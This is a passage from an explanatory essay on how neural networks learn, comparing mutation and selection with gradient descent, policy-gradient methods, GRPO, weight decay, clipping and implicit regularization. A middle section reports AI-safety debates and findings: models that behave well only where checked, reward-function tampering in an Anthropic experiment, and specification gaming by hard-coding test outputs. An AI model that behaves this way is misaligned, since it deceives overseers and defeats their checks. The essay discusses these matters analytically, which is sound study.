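The larger β is, the less often a harmful mutation survives. When mutations are small, the parameters move on average as they would under full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise. For the one-weight network at w = 1, with β = 1 and σ = 0.01, the learning rate is 0.00005 and the average step is 0.0004. A typical mutation is 25 times as large, so each step is mostly noise, with a slight bias toward lower loss. A mutation that lowers the weight by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.08, and the procedure still keeps it 92% of the time.

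If β is infinite, the procedure rejects every mutation that raises the loss, and the average step is about 0.4σ long however steep the slope is. Whitelam and colleagues identify this with clipped gradient descent, which limits the size of the gradient before using it. This resembles a household thermostat, which responds only to the direction of the error, more than cruise control, whose correction is proportional to the error.

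Whitelam and colleagues also checked the mathematics by simulation. They trained a network with 30 hidden units and 90 parameters to reproduce a sine wave, starting from the same weights and using either gradient descent or mutation with infinite β. Individual mutation runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely, apart from some discrepancy in the largest weights. Both methods used tiny steps, so the researchers compared all the weights after a million steps of gradient descent and ten million mutations. For a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 mutation runs was essentially the same network that gradient descent produced.

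The agreement was looser for individual runs when β was finite. With β at 1,000, single runs looked little like gradient descent, although the average of 1,000 runs resembled it. Larger mutations break the correspondence. The procedure still learns when they are somewhat larger, but along a different path, and beyond some size it stops learning in any reasonable time. More elaborate schemes, such as those in which networks in a population communicate or mutations change a network's structure, do not reduce to simple gradient descent either. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, by Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, reports another equivalence between the two kinds of training, which also holds only in a limit.

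### One equation for both

A more general unification comes from evolutionary biology. Frank (2025), in *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning*, writes the change in the parameters as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

The force f is usually the slope of performance, and the metric M rescales the movement in each direction. The bias b covers changes that do not come directly from the slope at the current point, such as Polyak's momentum term, and ξ is noise with an average of zero. In plain SGD, f is the negative of the loss gradient, M is the learning rate, b is zero, and ξ is gradient noise. Adam, which AdamW builds on, uses momentum and also scales each parameter separately, so its M is more complicated.

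For natural selection, Frank starts from the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts. The first comes from some types becoming more common and others rarer. It equals the covariance of fitness with the trait, which is the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness on the trait, so M is the variance and f is the slope. The second comes from the types themselves changing between generations, and it becomes b.

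Suppose a population of one-weight networks has three equally common types, with weights of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and each type leaves copies in proportion to 20 minus its loss. The losses are 8.82, 8 and 7.22, so the copies are in the ratio 11.18 to 12 to 12.78, and the average weight rises from 1 to about 1.0044. Frank's method gives the same rise. The slope of the copy numbers on the weight is 8, which is the earlier slope of the loss with its sign reversed. Dividing by the average copy number, about 12, gives a slope of relative fitness of 0.667. Multiplying this by the variance of the weights, 0.00667, gives 0.0044.

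The same example also shows a difference between the two processes. Adding 1,000 to the loss, as in the previous section, leaves every gradient step unchanged. Adding 1,000 to the fitness of every type in this population leaves the slope at 8 but slows selection by a factor of about 84, because selection depends on fitness relative to the average.

Selection also reduces the population's M. Without new mutations, the type with weight 1.1 eventually takes over, the variance falls to zero and the average stops changing. The slope of the loss at 1.1 is still −7.6, almost as steep as at the start, so gradient descent from the same point would continue towards 3.

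Frank says that the law is not an empirical hypothesis. It follows from the definition of a change in an average, once the terms are named, and it applies to processes that nobody would call learning. If lightning happened to kill the three shortest-legged wolves in a pack, average leg length would rise, fitness would correlate with leg length, and the Price equation would give a positive slope, even though leg length made no difference to which wolves died. A careful user of the law would move that part of the change into ξ, but only by using information about the lightning that the equation does not contain. Because the equation fits selection, SGD and accidents like this one equally well, we can't use it to settle whether selection is feedback.

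Frank arranges algorithms along a spectrum by where they get their information. At one end, Newton's method computes both the slope and the curvature at a single point. At the other end, purely population-based methods get both from the spread of many variants. SGD lies in between, since it averages exact slopes over a sample of examples. M and f therefore appear in every row of the comparison, and the word "literal" refers to differences in how the algorithms obtain them.

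### Does the same average motion mean the same mechanism?

No single run follows the average of 1,000 runs, and a lineage evolves only once. This alone would not be decisive, since SGD is noisy too. A better test is to change the right answer and see how each loop responds. Suppose it changes from 6 to −6 while w is 1. Both loops respond, but only SGD changes what it proposes. The error becomes −8, and the next gradient step moves the weight down. In the mutation procedure, the next mutation is still as likely to go up as down, and the new answer affects only whether that mutation survives.

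Working from scores also becomes inefficient as networks grow. Finite differences need two forward passes per weight, or 248 million for GPT-2. Random mutation avoids testing each weight separately, but typically only about 1/√N of the length of a random change in N dimensions lies along the gradient. For GPT-2 this is about one part in 11,000, and the rest of the change is perpendicular to the gradient.

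Experiments mostly support this, with some exceptions. According to *Playing Atari with few neurons*, neuroevolution matches the best methods on reinforcement-learning problems that small networks can solve, but generally does worse in the high-dimensional search spaces of deep networks. Whitelam and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which evolutionary methods were competitive with gradient methods on hard reinforcement-learning problems, where gradient methods also have to work from rewards.

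Natural selection is feedback at the level of the lineage, over generations, while gradient descent is feedback within each step. One could reasonably object that mechanisms shouldn't matter here, because the 1943 essay classified objects by their behaviour alone, so two processes that behave alike should fall in the same class. But the essay's test for feedback is whether signals arrive while the behaviour is under way, and a single mutation, like the snake's strike, receives none. The lineage does receive a signal, because each new mutation starts from whatever survived the last test.

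In the discussion of *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), one commenter proposes the gut bacterium *E. coli* as a better biological counterpart of gradient descent. The bacterium alternates between swimming in a roughly straight line and tumbling at random, and it moves towards food because it tumbles less often when conditions are improving. Like the mutation procedure, it computes no direction, and it does not represent where the food is. But a sensor in the cell detects the surrounding chemicals, and the result changes what the cell does next. The mutation procedure likewise has a line of code that computes ΔL. In a flask of competing bacteria, no sensor or line of code compares the competitors, and the only comparison is the outcome of the competition.

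Feedback can therefore be more or less literal. SGD computes an error with a sign and a size and uses it to construct each change. A swimming bacterium and a neuroevolution program make changes at random, compute whether the result is better or worse, and use that comparison to keep or abandon the changes. Natural selection gets the effect of a comparison without computing one. The shared mathematics shows that all of them can go downhill on average, but they do so by different mechanisms.

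CuriousApe11 asks whether people are wrong to compare gradient descent with natural selection. Natural selection shaped the brain's architecture, starting state and learning rules. In machine learning, engineers choose the architecture and starting values, and gradient descent is the learning rule. The counterpart of gradient descent would then be changes in the connections between brain cells during a lifetime, and the counterpart of evolution would be the engineers. One answer in the thread broadly agrees, but adds that another school of thought, associated with the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, holds that evolution built more of the adult mind directly and that learning within a lifetime plays a smaller role. On that view, the usual comparison is less misplaced.

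### What the contrast supports in arguments about AI

The comparison matters to people who disagree about how hard it will be to control advanced AI systems. AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* that it will be fairly easy. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a critical response.

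Pope and Belrose's main comparison is with people. Parents and employers cannot open a brain and calculate which connections to change, so they have to rely on rewards, punishments and persuasion. Developers can do this calculation for a neural network, because the training program has access to every weight. Pope and Belrose call this white-box optimisation. In the comments on *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose*, Belrose defends the argument and says she thinks it holds for nearly any system that developers align with white-box methods instead of incentives or prompts, not only for language models.

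The argument also applies to evolution, which likewise had to work through results. One commenter in the same discussion, who disputes other parts of the essay, agrees with Pope and Belrose that white-box access is an advantage and that evolution is a misleading analogy for many aspects of the problem, since gradient-based optimisation probably has different training dynamics. The preceding comparison largely supports this view. Evolution had one coarse signal per organism, while a developer has a slope for every weight at every step, computed from the right answer. Anyone who argues that training must go wrong because evolution, a similar process, produced creatures with goals of their own should explain why this difference does not matter.

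*Quick takes on AI is easy to control* replies that having the weights is a reason for hope, but that there is a huge gap between having them and knowing what goes on inside the network, and that progress in interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, is too slow. This is true, but it does not quite answer the claim, because gradient descent uses the weights without anyone understanding them.

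The more serious reply is that a precise training signal does not determine what the trained model pursues. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argue this in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), as do Yudkowsky and Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Gradient descent adjusts a model's outputs on the training data, and different models can produce the same outputs for different reasons.

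Suppose a tiny network multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results, and the two inputs are equal in every training example, such as 2 and 2 with a right answer of 6. Weights of 3 and 0 fit perfectly, and so do weights of 0 and 3. The loss and every slope are zero in both cases, so even an exact gradient gives no information favouring one pair of weights over the other. If the inputs after training are 2 and 0, the first pair gives an output of 6 and the second gives 0.

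This reply does not depend on evolution being a good model of training. In the evolutionary example, selection favoured ancestors who sought out sweet, energy-rich food, and people now buy sweeteners with almost no calories. As an answer to CuriousApe11 points out, the general claim is that a model trained on some reward need not have that reward as its goal, and other examples or arguments would support it equally well. Showing that gradient descent is more precise than selection therefore weakens the analogy but not the general claim.

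Pope and Belrose's answer to this again depends on something evolution could not do. Once a developer notices that the two inputs always match, adding a single training example with inputs 2 and 0 and a right answer of 6 lets the gradient remove the wrong solution. Developers can run many controlled experiments, reset the model between them, and train again on whatever they find. Belrose adds that these experiments can include a model that keeps learning after release. Pope and Belrose expect each generation of controllable AI to help control the next.

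Another commenter there objects that this last step needs more than the ability to contain a model. Suppose that systems smarter than people behave well where people can check them and badly where people cannot. Developers might safely get a lot of work out of such systems for a time, but they would have no examples of the bad behaviour to train against and no assurance about the next generation. The disagreement depends on whether developers can find the equivalent of the "2 and 0" example before it comes up in use, which the precision of the gradient does not settle.

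## Does the account still hold when the model is trained on rewards?

In pretraining, the next word of the text serves as the right answer. Much of what people want from a language model has no single right answer. A request for advice, for example, has many good replies. But a person or a program can often judge a finished reply, so developers follow pretraining with training on rewards, which are numbers that score the model's output. This stage uses evaluative feedback instead of the instructive feedback used in pretraining.

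### From a score to a slope

The usual method is the policy gradient. A policy is a rule that gives each possible answer a probability, and a language model is one. Each step works like this:

1. The program samples an answer from the model's probabilities.
2. A person, a checking program or another model gives the answer a reward.
3. The program subtracts a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward the model gets on that question.
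4. The update raises the log-probability of the sampled answer in proportion to what is left, or lowers it if the remainder is negative.

The difficulty is that the reward may come from a person's opinion or a set of software tests, and nobody can run backpropagation through those. The derivation in OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its teaching material on reinforcement learning, gets round this. Write π(a) for the probability of answer a and r(a) for its reward. Training should raise the expected reward, J = Σ π(a) r(a). The rewards don't depend on the parameters, so ∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a). The slope of a logarithm, log x, is 1/x, which means that ∇π(a) equals π(a) ∇log π(a), and therefore

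∇J = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a).

The slope of the expected reward is an average over answers drawn from the model itself. The reward for one sampled answer, multiplied by the slope of that answer's log-probability, is an unbiased estimate of this average. Subtracting the same baseline b from every reward doesn't change the average, because Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) is the slope of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its slope is zero.

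Suppose a model has only two answers, A and B, with equal scores, so softmax gives each a probability π of ½. A gets a reward r of 1 and B gets 0, so the average reward r̄ is ½. The gradient of expected reward with respect to A's score is π(r − r̄) = ½ × (1 − ½) = 0.25, and for B's score it is −0.25.

Without a baseline, sampling A raises A's score by 0.5 (times η), and sampling B changes nothing because its reward is 0, so the average change in A's score is 0.25. With a baseline of ½, sampling either answer raises A's score by 0.25 and lowers B's by the same amount, so every sample gives the exact gradient. In larger problems a baseline doesn't eliminate the noise, but it can reduce it a great deal. If every reward were 1,000 higher and there were no baseline, A's score would change by +500.5 or −500, depending on which answer was sampled. The average would still be 0.25, but detecting it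 would take an enormous number of samples.

Much of the computation is the same as in pretraining. The slope of log π(A) with respect to the scores is 1 − π for the sampled answer and −π for the others, which is again the target minus the predicted probability. The program runs the same backward pass, treating the model's own answer as the right one, then multiplies the result by reward minus baseline.

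### A loss that does not measure anything

Software for training networks expects a loss to minimise, so programmers write one with the gradient they need. They weight each log-probability by the reward minus the baseline, average the results and reverse the sign. OpenAI warns that this isn't a loss in the ordinary sense, because it does not estimate expected reward, and the data used to compute it change with every update, since they come from the current model.

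In a batch with one A and one B from the two-answer model, the weights are ½ and −½ and the two log-probabilities are equal, so the loss is exactly 0. A model that always answers A also has a loss of 0, because its reward always equals its baseline and every weight is 0. The average reward is ½ for the first model and 1 for the second.

Minimising the loss on one batch is no safer. In the first batch, the loss equals ¼(log π(B) − log π(A)), which falls without limit as B's probability goes to zero, although the expected reward can never exceed 1. When a network uses the same weights for every question, driving down the loss on one batch can ruin its answers to other questions. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used refinement, guards against this by removing the incentive to move an answer's probability further once it has changed by a set fraction from its value when the program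 sampled the answer. If the fraction is 20%, that batch stops pushing A's probability up once it reaches 0.6.

When a model is trained on rewards, the objective is expected reward, but the code differentiates a different quantity. Practices that depend on monitoring the loss, such as early stopping, therefore have to use the average reward instead.

### The same formula as selection, applied to something else

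Evolutionary game theory describes selection with the replicator equation. A type with population share x and fitness u changes its share at the rate x(u − ū), where ū is the average fitness. If two types each have a share of ½ and their fitnesses are 1 and 0, the first type's share grows at a rate of 0.25. The policy gradient also gave 0.25, from what looks like the same formula.

But the policy gradient changes the score by that amount, while the replicator equation changes the share. To compare them, we have to convert the change in score into a change in probability. Under softmax, a small change in π(A) equals π(A)π(B) times the change in the gap between the scores. The gap grows at 0.5, so A's probability grows at 0.125, half as fast as under selection. The difference is much greater when the good answer is rare. If its probability is 1%, selection raises it at a rate of 0.0099 and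 the policy gradient at about 0.0002, which is fifty times slower.

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) traces the delay to the extra factor of π and demonstrates it in a coin game. The learner wins 1 if its coin matches the opponent's and loses 1 otherwise. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. Regret is how far the learner's total falls short of the best single choice in hindsight. Under the policy gradient, regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, because by the time the opponent switched, the learner gave tails so little probability that the score for tails could hardly rise. Adding a third move that always loses made regret grow in direct proportion to the number of rounds. A method equivalent to the replicator equation in discrete steps kept its regret constant.

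The natural policy gradient does reproduce the replicator equation exactly. It measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change instead of how much the scores do, which cancels the factor of π. The scores of A and B then move at rates of ½ and −½, so the gap between them grows at a rate of 1 and A's probability grows at a rate of 0.25. Computing a natural gradient for a whole network takes a lot of computation, so Hennes and colleagues apply the correction only at the softmax and use ordinary gradients everywhere else, which is a one-line code change. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics*, a 2021 analysis of PPO, finds that PPO also takes the replicator form in the limit of tiny steps, provided the program's estimates of each answer's value are exact.

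The identity holds for only some kinds of selection. *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (2020) points out that the replicator equation does not always describe gradient ascent. It does when fitness is fixed, as rewards usually are. When fitness depends on what the rest of the population is doing, there may be no function whose gradient the equation follows.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a case where reward training of a real network acts like selection among ready-made behaviours. They fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, on transcripts from two invented characters. "Alice" correctly answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The questions were otherwise identical. The fine-tuned model answered as each character about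 half of the time.

They then rewarded correct answers on A-labelled questions only. The model came to answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A and fell from 0.40 to zero on B. The researchers designed the setting to give a clear result and say that it may not resemble natural failures, but rewarding one part of Alice's behaviour did spread the whole character, including the refusals.

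Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that plain policy gradients favour answers that are already common. Suppose two answers both earn 1 and a third earns 0, and the first two start at probabilities of ½ and ¼. The first one's score rises twice as fast as the second's, so its lead grows. The two earn the same reward, so this preference comes from the algorithm. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of their probabilities would never change.

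Reward training still works differently from selection. The training program compares each answer's reward with the average and computes the exact slope of the answer's log-probability with respect to every weight. It lacks only the slope of the reward. Reward training therefore falls between supervised training, which has all the slopes, and random mutation, which has none.

### Scoring an answer against its siblings

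PPO gets its baseline from a second network, the value function, which learns to predict the reward. According to the *DeepSeekMath* report (2024), this network is typically about as large as the model itself, and it is hard to train accurately because the reward usually arrives only at an answer's last token.

The report introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network. The program samples a group of answers to the same question and scores them all. It then computes each answer's weight by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. DeepSeek used 64 answers per question. If 16 are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets a weight of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is right, its weight is about 7.9. If all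 64 are right, or all are wrong, every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, changes the training objective. When a model gets a question right with probability p, the division multiplies that question's gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is about 10 at p = 1% and 2 at p = 50%. The same small increase in p therefore counts about five times as much on the harder question. With large groups and answers of equal length, and leaving out GRPO's clipping and penalty terms, training does gradient ascent on the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p, although nobody chose that function as a goal.

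DeepSeek applied GRPO to about 144,000 questions from two sets, one of grade-school problems and one of competition mathematics. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on the grade-school benchmark and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the competition benchmark. It also rose on two Chinese benchmarks not used in this training. DeepSeek kept the method for later models, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, and it remains in use. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a now common arrangement in which a checking program called a verifier gives 1 to an answer equivalent to the known one and 0 to anything else.

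In the basic version of GRPO, every token of an answer gets the same weight, so a mistaken step in a solution that happens to end correctly becomes more likely along with the good steps. DeepSeek also tried scoring each reasoning step separately and giving each token the sum of the scores for its own step and all later steps.

### Which parts compute an error?

Reward minus baseline has a sign and drives the updates, as an error signal would, but it doesn't measure distance from a goal, because the baseline is the model's own average reward and rises as the model improves. The updates average to zero when every answer the model still gives earns the same reward, whether that reward is 1 or 0. The model never samples an answer with probability zero, so no update corrects its absence.

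When a verifier scores answers, the code has a reference value, the known correct answer. But the verifier returns only pass or fail, so wrong answers of 7 and 7,000 both get a reward of 0. Most of the information from the comparison, such as the size of the error, never reaches the update.

Some other parts of reward training are feedback in the full 1943 sense:

| Part | What it computes | Reference value | What the error corrects |
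|---|---|---|---|
| Value function | A predicted reward | The reward that came | The value network |
| Reward model | The chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 | The person's choice | The reward model |
| Direct preference optimization | The same chance, worked out from the language model's own probabilities | The person's choice | The language model |
| Penalty for drift | The language model's probabilities | Those of a stored earlier model | The language model |

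The value function learns by minimizing squared error, as the one-weight network did. If it predicts 0.3 and the reward is 1, the error is 0.7.

A reward model is a network that stands in for human judges. Developers usually fit it to pairs of answers to the same question, labeled with which one a person preferred. It scores each answer and turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the person preferred one over the other. If it gives the preferred answer a 70% chance, the error is 0.3. The language model then trains on these scores, so any mistakes left in the reward model become part of the reward. DeepSeek's report discusses retraining the reward model on the language model's newest answers, because an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise a language model that has changed.

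Direct preference optimization removes both the reward model and the sampling. It scores each answer by how much its log-probability has grown since the start of training, and it fits those scores directly to people's choices. At the start every score is zero, so each pair gets a probability of ½ and an error of ½. The data are fixed and the loss measures how well the model predicts the choices, so this is ordinary supervised training and the earlier account applies unchanged.

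The penalty for drift is the most thermostat-like part of PPO and GRPO. It grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model before reward training, and so pulls them back. Developers add it because a model trained too hard on a flawed reward model learns to exploit its flaws.

### Is reward what the trained model aims at?

Setting aside modifications like GRPO's, the updates increase expected reward on average, but this doesn't settle whether the trained model aims at reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that it generally does not. He limits the claim to policy-gradient methods such as PPO. By a "reward optimizer" he means a system that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

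His argument starts from the idea that a reward strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded action. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. The updates strengthen the computations for recognising trash, grabbing it and finding the can. Later the robot becomes clever enough to work out that it could press the button itself. No past update has strengthened button-seeking, and pressing the button would change the robot so that it no longer puts trash away. If it now aims to clear trash, it has a reason to leave the button alone.

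Turner argues that selecting models for high reward need not produce models that pursue reward, just as selection for reproduction did not produce animals that aim at it. He adds that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the robot's goal is the only red object in every training room, training favours reaching red objects just as much as reaching the goal. Similarly, more than one pair of weights in the two-input network fit the data equally well.

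The algebra supports part of this. Reward is a multiplier in the update and is normally not an input to the network, so nothing in the definition of policy-gradient training makes reward the model's goal. A model could still acquire that goal. If thoughts about reward occur and lead to rewarded actions, the multiplier strengthens them just as it would strengthen thoughts about trash.

One reply is that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning methods. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* attributes this argument to Gwern, a well-known independent writer on AI. The natural candidates are methods that plan, since a program that searches possible futures for the one with the most reward does aim at reward. Turner agrees about AIXI, a theoretical agent that does only this, but doubts that any real system approaches it. He suspects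 the key factor is how much of a system's computation at the time of use is search.

For language models, the more important reply is about pretraining. Turner had argued that a system early in training has no thoughts about reward for the updates to strengthen. But a language model is pretrained on a great deal of text about rewards, and about AI systems that pursue them, before it receives any reward. Turner has since withdrawn the argument for this reason, and he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary reward training will not produce it spontaneously. He would count himself wrong if a system trained this way chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time, across varied settings, and tried to influence the reward signal itself.

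His evidence is limited so far. He cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment in which Anthropic nudged a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, and the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This was a single experiment on a model that newer ones have long surpassed, and it measured only tampering. A model could also choose ordinary-looking actions because they earn reward, and Turner says nobody knows how to test for this reliably. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a pattern from its training text.

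He distinguishes this from specification gaming, which he says happens often. For example, a model may hard-code the outputs that software tests expect instead of writing a working program. Gaming doesn't require the model to desire reward. The tests are the loop's only sensor, and a hard-coded program that passes them earns the same reward as a working one, so the update makes both more likely.

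## Why does gradient descent not follow the stated loss exactly?

Supervised training avoids the problem of a flawed reward, but even there the parameters don't follow the stated loss exactly. Engineers deliberately change the update to keep runs stable or weights small. Taking finite steps on small samples of data also has the unintended effect of changing the path training takes. In both cases one can look for an effective objective, the function (if there is one) whose minimisation best describes what training does.

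### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, to limit the growth of the weights and to stop the network from fitting quirks of its training data. With plain SGD the update becomes

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ) − ηλθ,

where λ sets the strength of the decay. According to *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025), this is exactly SGD on L + (λ/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters, because the slope of the added term is λθ. The one-weight network, with input 2 and right answer 6, settles at a weight of 2.4 instead of 3 if λ is 1. The output there is 4.8. Error times input, 1.2 × 2, pushes the weight up by exactly as much as the decay pulls it down. An error has to remain to hold the weight against the decay, just as the cruise control needed one to hold the throttle open.

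With plain SGD, weight decay has the same effect as adding an L2 penalty to the loss, so the effective objective is known. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) points out that this equivalence fails for optimizers with momentum and for Adam. Adam rescales each parameter's gradient, including the penalty's contribution, while AdamW applies the decay separately, after the rescaling.

*Cautious Weight Decay* suggests that AdamW minimises the stated loss under the constraint that no weight exceeds 1/λ in size. This limit appears in a simplified optimizer that moves each weight by η per step in the direction that lowers the loss, however steep the slope is. The decay, ηλw, cancels this step when w reaches 1/λ. With λ at 1, the one-weight network would stop at 1. With λ at 0.1, the limit is 10, so the weight reaches 3 as if there were no decay, whereas an L2 penalty of the same strength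 would stop it at 2.93. This argument does not prove the result for AdamW, because it lacks a quantity that is certain to decrease during training. To correct all such distortions, the paper applies decay only to weights that the optimizer is already moving towards zero.

### Gradient clipping

Engineers cap, or clip, large gradients so that no single one can move the parameters very far. Clipping can also change where training ends.

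Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, which is its prediction for each of three examples, and the right answers are 0, 0 and 10. If the stated loss is half the squared error, averaged over the examples, it is lowest when θ is the average answer, 3.33. Suppose SGD uses one example per step and clips each slope to between −1 and 1. While θ is between 0 and 1, the example with answer 10 pushes θ up by the learning rate η at each visit, and each of the other two pushes it down by ηθ. The pushes balance when 2θ = 1, so θ settles near 0.5. The stated loss there is about 15.1, compared with 11.1 at its minimum.

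This procedure still minimises a loss, but one that equals half the squared error for errors up to 1 and continues as a straight line beyond that. The slope of this loss is the clipped slope. Statisticians call this function the Huber loss and use it to limit the influence of outliers. With more parameters, there may be no such function. For example, if the stated loss is an elongated bowl and the program clips the length of the whole gradient, no function has the clipped gradient as its gradient.

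Most training programs clip the gradient of a whole minibatch instead of each example's, so the result also depends on the batch size. With minibatches of two from the same three examples, the pair of zeros pushes θ down by at most η, while each pair containing the 10 pulls it towards 5. These updates balance at θ = 4.5, on the other side of the stated minimum. With all three examples at every step, clipping doesn't change the end point, and θ reaches the stated minimum of 3.33.

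*Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) proves that clipping noisy gradients unavoidably biases SGD, because the average of the clipped gradients differs from the clipped average gradient. For any threshold up to twice the size of the noise, there is a loss for which clipped SGD settles where the gradient isn't zero. The paper also shows that with full-batch gradients, clipping changes only how fast training goes at first.

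A threshold that adapts to the run doesn't solve this either. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) analyses clipping each gradient to a chosen quantile of the gradient sizes, such as the median. One of its examples, with numbers filled in, has two equally likely losses, ½(θ + 2)² and ½θ², so the stated loss is lowest at θ = −1. For any positive θ the slopes are θ + 2 and θ. The program takes the smaller slope as the median and clips the larger one to it, so every step moves θ towards 0, where the run stops. *U-Clip* (2023) instead saves the part of each gradient that clipping removes and adds it to the next gradient, which makes the clipped updates unbiased on average.

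### What a finite step does

Even without decay or clipping, gradient descent departs from the stated loss because its steps have a finite length. Each step uses the slope at its starting point throughout, whereas in smooth descent, or gradient flow, the parameters move continuously and the slope updates at every instant.

If the loss is L = ½θ², θ starts at 1 and the learning rate η is 0.1, then the slope at the start is 1 and one gradient descent step ends at θ = 0.9. Continuous descent for the same time, t = 0.1, slows down as the slope flattens and ends at 0.9048.

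Numerical analysts describe such gaps using backward error analysis, which looks for a slightly different problem that an approximate calculation solves almost exactly, rather than measuring how far the calculation is from the right answer. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) applied this technique to full-batch gradient descent. Here, g is the gradient ∇L(θ) and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as θ moves.

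1. Smooth descent over a time η ends at θ − ηg + (η²/2)Hg, ignoring terms in η³ and higher.
2. A real step ends at θ − ηg, so the gap is (η²/2)Hg.
3. Smooth descent would close the gap if its slope were g + (η/2)Hg instead of g.
4. Hg is half the gradient of ‖g‖², so this new slope is the gradient of L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

The last expression is the modified loss, which adds to L a penalty for steep slopes that is proportional to the learning rate. Gradient descent steps on L stay close to smooth descent on this modified loss. Barrett and Dherin call the penalty implicit gradient regularization. Implicit regularization is a preference among solutions that comes from the training algorithm rather than the stated loss.

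For L = ½θ², the modified loss is ½θ² + 0.025θ², which is 5% steeper. Smooth descent on it for one step's worth of time ends at 0.9003, much closer to the real 0.9 than the 0.9048 given by the stated loss. Barrett and Dherin prove that the error in one step shrinks with η² relative to the stated loss and with η³ relative to the modified loss. Halving η to 0.05 in the example cuts the first error by a factor of about 4 and the second by about 8.

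In this example, the penalty on steepness only speeds the parameters towards the same minimum. The gradient is zero at any minimum, so the penalty is zero there too, and every global minimum of the stated loss is also a global minimum of the modified loss. Local minima also stay where they are, and Barrett and Dherin stress that the effect does not help gradient descent escape from them. The penalty changes the path the parameters take, and when many solutions fit the data equally well, that path can determine which one they reach.

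Barrett and Dherin tested this on five-layer networks trained to classify MNIST's handwritten digits, with learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5 and layers of 50 to 1,600 units. Among networks that fitted the training data perfectly, those with larger learning rates and more parameters ended with smaller average squared gradients and higher test accuracy. A larger learning rate also changes other things about a run, so this correlation is consistent with the theory but doesn't show that the penalty caused these results.

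### What minibatches add

With minibatches, the correction can move the minimum itself. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, considered SGD that splits the data into m minibatches and uses each one once per epoch. They proved that, averaged over all the orders in which the minibatches could come, the parameters after an epoch stay close to smooth descent on

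L + (η/4m) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ‖²,

where Lₖ is the loss on minibatch k. The penalty is now the average squared gradient of the individual minibatches. Their gradients can cancel out at the minimum of L without being zero one by one, so the penalty need not vanish there.

The term arises because each minibatch's gradient depends on where earlier steps left the parameters. Smooth descent on the full loss includes the effect of every minibatch's movement on every minibatch's gradient. In SGD, a minibatch's step affects the gradients of later minibatches but not its own, which is computed before the step. Averaging over each order and its reverse leaves only these self-effects missing, and their sum gives the penalty.

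Two training examples are enough to show the shift. One has loss ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at 1. The other has loss (3/2)(θ + 1)², which is lowest at −1 and curves three times as strongly. The stated loss is their average, which has slope 2θ + 1 and is lowest at −0.5. With one example per step and η at 0.1, the slope of the modified loss is larger by 0.025 × (10θ + 8), which moves the minimum to −0.533.

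At θ = −0.5 the two examples' slopes are −1.5 and +1.5, which cancel. If the first example comes first, θ moves up to −0.35, where the second example's slope is 1.95, and the second step moves θ down to −0.545. In the other order, θ moves down to −0.65 and then back up to −0.485. The downward shift of 0.045 is larger than the upward shift of 0.015 because the second example's loss is more strongly curved, so its slope changes more when θ moves. The average θ therefore drifts down, and with the order chosen at random each epoch it settles at −0.541.

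| Where θ settles, at the end of each epoch | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum of the stated loss | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| Minimum of the modified loss | −0.533 | −0.504 |
| SGD, average over random orders | −0.541 | −0.504 |
| SGD, first example always first | −0.622 | −0.511 |
| SGD, second example always first | −0.459 | −0.496 |
| SGD with an independent random draw at each step, average | −0.500 | −0.500 |

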